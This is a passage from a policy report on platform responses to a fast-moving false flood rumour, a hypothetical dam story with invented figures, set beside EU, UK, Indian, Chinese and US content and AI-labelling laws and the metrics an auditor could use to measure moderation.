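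| What the platform does | Size of the family | Posts avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 posts | 0% |
| Halves reach from hour 1 to hour 24, then restores it | 3.2 posts | 20% |
| Removes the post after 24 hours | 2.8 posts | 29% |
| Halves reach for the first 24 hours, then restores it | 1.7 posts | 56% |
| Halves reach for the first 24 hours, then removes the post | 1.5 posts | 63% |

Immediate temporary demotion prevents more posts than removal a day later. But if the platform takes an hour to start, demotion prevents only 20% of posts, compared with 29% for the late removal, because 70% of the direct reactions have already happened. Temporary demotion therefore works only if software applies it automatically to a subject that staff have already named. It would come too late for the first posts about the gates, which appear before anyone has noticed the story.

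If the water authority did open the gates, the first resident's accurate report would also spread 56% less. The platform is in effect deciding that a false alarm about the dam would be worse than a true one that fewer people see. That may be right when people could die in a panic, but it could be badly wrong if the town needs to evacuate. First-hand reports and official warnings would need an exemption from the start.

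Fair treatment would also require several safeguards:

- **Notice.** The platform should tell the author at once that it has reduced the post's reach, on what subject and until when. This would help an operator who is testing which claims get through, so the company might delay the notice for accounts it suspects of belonging to a fake network.
- **A time limit.** The demotion should end automatically after 24 hours unless a named member of staff extends it, citing evidence that has arrived since.
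- **A quick appeal.** An appeal that takes a day is useless for a measure that lasts a day. Authors with evidence, such as a photograph of the open gates, should reach a person within an hour.
- **Compensation in reach.** If the post proves accurate, the platform could recommend it more strongly for a while, though this cannot help anyone who needed the warning yesterday.
- **Published results.** The company should report how many posts it held and how many turned out to be accurate. If half of them did, the measure would be hard to defend.

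Temporarily demoting a post is useful only if somebody can use the time to find out the truth. Within hours of the Southport attack, people were sharing a false name for the killer, and the police said the next day that it was wrong. A 24-hour demotion of posts with that name could have ended with a clear answer. The rumour that he was a Muslim asylum seeker was harder to settle, because the law restricted what the police could release about a 17-year-old suspect before his trial. A platform that had demoted those posts for 24 hours would have reached its deadline without an official answer, just as the rioting began. It would then have had to restore them or extend the restriction without knowing when it could end.

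## What the law requires and how compliance can be judged

In most democracies, the Halvern gates story is lawful, so a platform that demotes it for a day does so under its own rules. Laws can still affect what the platform does next. Some set a deadline for acting on a post after someone reports it. Others require a label on AI-generated content. A third group requires the company to study and reduce the risks of its service, but leaves decisions about particular posts to the company.

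| Law | Duty | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of the platform when the story moves to the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Process | In force for the largest platforms since August 2023 | Reduce the general risk, by means it chooses |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Label | In force since August 2026, with one extension to 2 December | Nothing, because a person typed the story |
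| India's amended IT Rules | Deadline and label | In force since 20 February 2026 | Remove the post within three hours if a court or the government orders it |
| China's labelling measures | Label | In force since 1 September 2025 | Nothing, though other Chinese rules ban rumours |
| UK Online Safety Act | Process | Duties on illegal content in force since March 2025 | Nothing, unless the post is a crime |
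| California's AB 2655 | Deadline and label | Blocked by a federal judge in August 2025 | Nothing, because it covered only election deepfakes |

None of these laws lists false claims, so legislators don't have to amend them every time a story changes, and platforms remain responsible for keeping up.

### The EU's duty to manage risks

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires these platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These include negative effects on elections, civic discourse, public security and public health. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems, moderation and terms contribute to each risk.

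Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. It lists several, such as changing the terms of service, adjusting the recommender system or marking deepfakes prominently, but the company chooses which to use.

An annual assessment cannot predict the gates story, but it could examine how long the company takes to notice such a story and revise a rule. Since the Act requires companies to examine their terms and enforcement, a regulator could reasonably treat a 60-day revision process as a risk in itself, though no decision so far has done so.

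Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. A Halvern resident could switch to that feed, but this would not slow the story's spread to other users.

Under Article 36, the European Commission can order platforms to assess and limit their contribution to a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can do so only on the recommendation of the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. Platforms choose which measures to take. An order can last up to three months and be extended by up to three more. The Commission's log of its main enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, lists no crisis order.

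### The disinformation code

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation adds detail to these general duties. It began as a voluntary agreement and became part of the DSA's framework on 1 July 2025. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), it contains 43 commitments, including cutting off advertising income for disinformation and supporting fact-checkers, and an independent auditor checks compliance every year. The Commission treats the code as a benchmark for judging whether a platform has met Article 35.

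Companies can still choose which commitments to accept, or leave the code altogether, as X did in 2023. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that platforms cut their commitments by 31% in early 2025, just before the code gained its new status. Microsoft dropped all the fact-checking measures, arguing they were disproportionate for its services. The fact-checkers' network EFCSN complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some companies were formally abandoning promises they had ignored for years while still presenting themselves as signatories.

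A platform that drops a commitment still has to reduce the risk some other way. An auditor then has to judge an improvised alternative, which is harder than checking whether the platform kept a specific promise.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By early November 2026 it had issued three fines under the DSA and had not reached a final decision in its case about TikTok and elections.

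| Company | Proceedings opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | About 24 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | About 28 months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | About 19 months |
| TikTok (elections) | 17 December 2024 | No decision listed by 6 November 2026 | About 23 months so far |

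None of the fines was for failing to deal with misinformation. AliExpress and Temu are shopping sites. eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* explains that X was fined for the misleading design of its blue checkmark, gaps in its advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The obstacles to researchers still matter here, because outsiders need data to measure how quickly a platform acts.

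The TikTok case is the closest to the subject of this report. Romania annulled its presidential election in December 2024 after suspicions of foreign interference, and the Commission began investigating whether people had manipulated TikTok's recommender system. Romania held the election again in May 2025. In January 2026 the Commission told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that the case was still open, and they called the slowness of the case "a danger to democracy", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The law sets no deadline for finishing such a case (The Brussels Times, *EU investigates TikTok following suspicions of interference in Romanian elections*).

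A case can change what a platform does while it is still open. TikTok announced a team of 120 experts for the Romanian elections and took steps to detect and label political accounts better. But the case also disrupted TikTok's yearly audit, because its auditor, KPMG, did not know what benchmarks the Commission was applying and so could not form an opinion on some of the company's duties, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*.

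On 6 November 2026 the Commission went further, issuing a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these risks itself but, in the Commission's view, had failed to analyse them properly. TikTok can still contest the finding. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to a feed that keeps serving false stories, but it would have to show harm, which is less direct in that case than for a teenager who sees hundreds of videos about self-harm.

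Compliance can take months even after a final decision. In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for fixing its advertising archive and data access, and X then had six months to carry it out. The national regulators' board considered the plan insufficient, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). If X meets the deadline, the fixes will be in place about three years after the case began.

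### Britain's narrower duty

The Online Safety Act also requires risk assessments, but for adults it mainly covers illegal content. Platforms must remove this content swiftly once they know about it. They must also assess the risk of foreign interference, which is a criminal offence in Britain, so the Act can apply to a state-backed campaign even when the campaign's individual claims are lawful.

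Ofcom proposed in June 2025 that some platforms should prepare protocols for a surge of illegal content during a crisis. These would resemble Meta's crisis protocol, except that a regulator could check whether a company had one. Because they would cover only illegal content, they would help with incitement to riot but not with the lawful rumour that started the riot.

### Laws that require AI labels

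Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in what the systems generate. It also requires "deployers", meaning those who use the systems professionally, to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act but gave only a short extension here. AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A code of practice published in June describes how to comply. It is voluntary, but another law firm,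 Stephenson Harwood, believes companies that don't sign it may face closer scrutiny.

Article 50 does not require a platform to read the marks. The DSA lists prominent markings for deepfakes among the measures a large platform may take, so the two laws work together only if the platform chooses that measure or a regulator presses for it. The duty to disclose deepfakes also does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A resident who made the Halvern newsreader as a joke would not have to label it, but the company behind the AI tool would have to mark the file.

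China gives platforms more of the labelling work, requiring them to check each file's metadata for a mark showing that it is AI-generated. Platforms must label a post as AI-generated if they find the mark, as possibly AI-generated if they find none but the user says AI made it, and as suspected if only their own detection suggests AI. The three levels are a sensible way to express uncertainty. However, AI providers may supply files without a visible label to users who request them and accept responsibility for labelling, so visible labelling depends partly on users' honesty.

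India's rules require large platforms to ask users whether a post is AI-generated, check the answer by technical means and display a label. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the image, but the government dropped that requirement before the rules took effect.

### Laws that set a deadline

India also cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government order to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three. They must now remove intimate images, including faked ones, within two hours of the victim's complaint. A platform that misses a deadline risks losing its legal immunity for what users post.

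The three-hour deadline starts when the order is issued, not when the post appears. If officials in Halvern needed until six in the evening to issue an order, the platform would have until nine to comply, six hours after the story about the gates appeared. A typical post on X receives most of its reactions within that time. The order would still prevent some later sharing, particularly if it covered copies.

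It would also let a government remove an accusation against a public body before anyone had checked it. The Bombay High Court recognised a similar danger in September 2024, when it struck down an Indian rule under which a government unit would have identified false statements about the government's own business.

In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a 24-hour removal deadline in the Loi Avia, a law against online hate. The provision would have required platforms to remove manifestly illegal content within 24 hours of a user reporting it, with a fine of up to €250,000 for a single failure. Truong and colleagues mention the law among those that required removal within 24 hours, but the provision never took effect.

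The Council concluded that the law's incentives would lead companies to remove whatever people reported, whether or not it was illegal. Platforms would have had to assess every reported post without a judge, however many arrived, and some would have raised difficult legal questions. The penalty would have applied from the first mistake, with no specific excuse for an honest error, but removing lawful posts carried no comparable penalty.

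France's Constitutional Council rejected a one-hour deadline for removing terrorist content and child abuse images, because the police alone would have decided what was illegal and a platform could not have obtained a court ruling in time. But in 2022 it accepted a French law applying the EU's one-hour deadline for terrorist content, which has a clearer definition and gives quick access to a judge. A short deadline is therefore easier to defend when an authority identifies a specific illegal post and a court can review the order. Misinformation rarely meets those conditions, because somebody first has to find out whether it is false.

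The DSA avoids fixed deadlines for this reason. It requires platforms to handle reports "in a timely manner" and to remove illegal content "expeditiously". This reduces the pressure to delete content before assessing it, but makes it harder to prove that a platform was too slow.

### American state laws in court

More than twenty American states have laws on deepfakes in elections. Most punish the people who make or spread the deepfakes, but California also tried to regulate platforms. Its AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report and label other deceptive content, mainly in the 120 days before an election. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that Section 230 blocked the law.

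The same judge struck down a companion law, AB 2839, on First Amendment grounds. That law targeted people who distributed such content, and the judge had earlier called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" because it also threatened satire and criticism that other people could answer. In January 2025, another federal judge refused on procedural grounds to suspend a Minnesota law. One challenger made parodies the law did not cover and the other had waited too long to sue, so the decision did not establish that the law was constitutional.

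Congress has set one deadline that is still in force. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Because a victim can say whether she consented, a platform can act without investigating a public event, as it would have had to do for the gates story.

### Which duty goes out of date first

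Labeling requirements become outdated fastest because they depend on technology. A new generator may leave no mark, and a new editing tool may make it unclear whether a picture counts as AI-generated. Regulators can keep the definition broad and put the technical details in a code that they update, as the EU has done. But labels become less informative as AI use spreads. If most videos contain some AI editing, labeling them all does little to help viewers identify the false ones.

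A three-hour deadline does not become obsolete in the same way, because its meaning does not change over time. But it starts only when somebody has identified an unlawful post, so a new narrative can spread for days without triggering it.

A duty to manage risk should last longest, because it applies to any story and any technology. But it is also the slowest to enforce, as the TikTok election case shows, and the easiest to satisfy on paper. To make it effective, a regulator needs measurements of what a platform did when the story changed.

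### The objection to risk duties

Some critics think a process duty can suppress speech as effectively as a deadline for removing posts. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of turnover for mishandling a risk to "civic discourse" may remove lawful posts to be safe, even though nobody ordered it to.

*EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, from the American think tank ITIF, cites a study in which 87.5% to 99.7% of deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube in three European countries were lawful. This is weak evidence against the DSA. Truong and colleagues note that the study's data do not separate comments that platforms removed from those that users deleted themselves. The comments also date from June and July 2023, before the DSA's duties applied to either platform. In addition, a lawful comment may still break a company's rules against spam or abuse.

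ITIF also cites a 2025 report in which Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee say the DSA has pushed companies to change their rules worldwide and has affected political speech and satire. The Commission usually replies by pointing to the 99% of decisions that companies made under their own terms of service, and to users' new rights to appeal. That answers the claim that the EU orders the removals, but it doesn't rule out indirect pressure. A company could write stricter terms to satisfy a regulator, and every resulting removal would count among the 99%.

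A regulator can reduce that pressure by judging the company's procedure rather than the number of posts it removes. It should also treat wrongful removals as failures under the same duty. Article 35 supports this because it requires companies to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights.

### What an auditor could measure

An auditor needs five measurements to judge whether a platform keeps pace:

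- **Prevalence** is the share of all views that go to misleading posts.
- **Views before action** counts how many people saw a post before the platform did anything about it.
- **Revision lag** is the wait for a rule that covers a new kind of content.
- **The wrongful-action rate** is the share of the platform's actions that an independent reviewer would reverse.
- **The appeal reversal rate** is the share of appealed decisions that the platform or an outside body reverses.

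Suppose an auditor studies 30 days of posts about the Halvern flood. All the figures are invented. The gates story appears on 1 March. On 3 March the water authority publishes its gate log, which shows that the gates stayed closed, and independent engineers confirm the log. The company's rule covers the story only in posts published from 21 March onward. The company reports that it removed 1,200 flood posts during the period, 95% of them within 24 hours of publication.

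The auditor takes a random sample of 20,000 views from the 40 million that flood posts received. Fact-checkers find that 300 of these were views of misleading posts. Prevalence is 300 / 20,000 = 1.5%, which implies that about 600,000 of the 40 million were views of misleading posts. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure would be between about 1.3% and 1.7%, or in a wider range if a few posts account for many of the sampled views.

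| Where the misleading views came from | Views in sample | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about a broken dam, before the company removed them | 75 | 150,000 | 25% |
| Posts about a broken dam that the company never found | 25 | 50,000 | 8% |
| Gates posts without a rule, before the log appeared | 120 | 240,000 | 40% |
| Gates posts without a rule, after the log appeared | 70 | 140,000 | 23% |
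| Gates posts under the new rule, before the company removed them | 10 | 20,000 | 3% |

The company's 95% figure is based only on posts it removed, which account for 28% of the misleading views. Another 63% of those views went to posts that no rule covered.

Blaming the company for all of those views would be unfair. The revision lag was 20 days, but for the first two days nobody could show that the story was false. If the company had changed its rule as soon as the log appeared, it could have prevented at most 140,000 views, or 23% of the total. Only a measure that does not depend on whether the story is true, such as a temporary demotion or a notice that the story was unconfirmed, could have reduced the 240,000 views before the log appeared.

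The auditor then rechecks a random 200 of the 1,200 removals and finds that 25 were wrong, including several neighbours' accurate warnings about flooded streets. The wrongful-action rate is 12.5%, so the company probably removed about 150 posts by mistake. Appeals give a different picture. 120 of the 1,200 authors appealed and 48 won, a reversal rate of 40%, which is far higher than the wrongful-action rate. Dividing the 48 reversals by all 1,200 removals gives 4%, which is far too low. If all 48 reversals were correct, about 102 wrongly removed posts have not been restored.

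Real appeal figures, such as the 30% of internal appeals that have succeeded in the EU, need the same caution. The European Commission also reports that outside dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Those bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in that period, so the 52% comes from a very small group of persistent users.

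The next audit should check whether avoidable views have fallen without a rise in wrongful removals. Without the second check, the company could improve its prevalence figure by removing every post that mentions the gates. The Commission has begun to ask for this kind of evidence elsewhere. In the plan that followed its fine, Temu promises "reliable metrics" to test whether its measures reduce the risk of illegal products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

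### Where the figures could come from

The auditor in Halvern had the company's full records. Outsiders have three main sources under the DSA: the public database of moderation decisions, the companies' transparency reports, and the data that researchers can request.

| Measure | DSA database | Transparency reports | Researcher access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | No, because it omits posts the platform left alone | Only if the company volunteers it | Yes, with a representative sample of views |
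| Views before action | Gives dates but no views | Usually not | Yes, if researchers recorded the views before removal or obtain the company's logs |
| Revision lag | No | No, though published rules may have a change log | Partly from public data; internal guidance needs a special request |
| Wrongful-action rate | No, because it does not contain the posts | Companies' own error rates for automated systems | Yes, if researchers can see removed posts |
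| Appeal reversals | No | Yes | Can help to check the company's figures |

The database is best for measuring delay, but even its dates need checking. Truong and colleagues discarded 2,949 TikTok records that gave 1 January 2000 as the creation date, and left out X because its data showed suspicious patterns. The reasons platforms give for their decisions can be just as unhelpful. ITIF looked at one day of filings from July 2024 and found that many platforms used the vague category "scope of platform service", and that another category combined illegal speech with speech that was harmful but legal.

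Transparency reports, which appear at least every six months, have to give accuracy figures for automated moderation in each language. These figures could reveal a system that works well in English but badly in Romanian. But the company decides what counts as an accurate decision, so a model that consistently misapplies a new rule could still score well.

Researchers can get closer to a proper audit. Article 40 entitles those who qualify to publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible, and they can use it to record when a story appears and how its audience grows. They have to save posts before they are removed, because removed posts disappear from the data. Academics have to apply through a national regulator, and justify the request, to get non-public records such as view logs or the date on which reviewers received new guidance. The auditor in Halvern needed the guidance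 date to calculate the company's revision lag.
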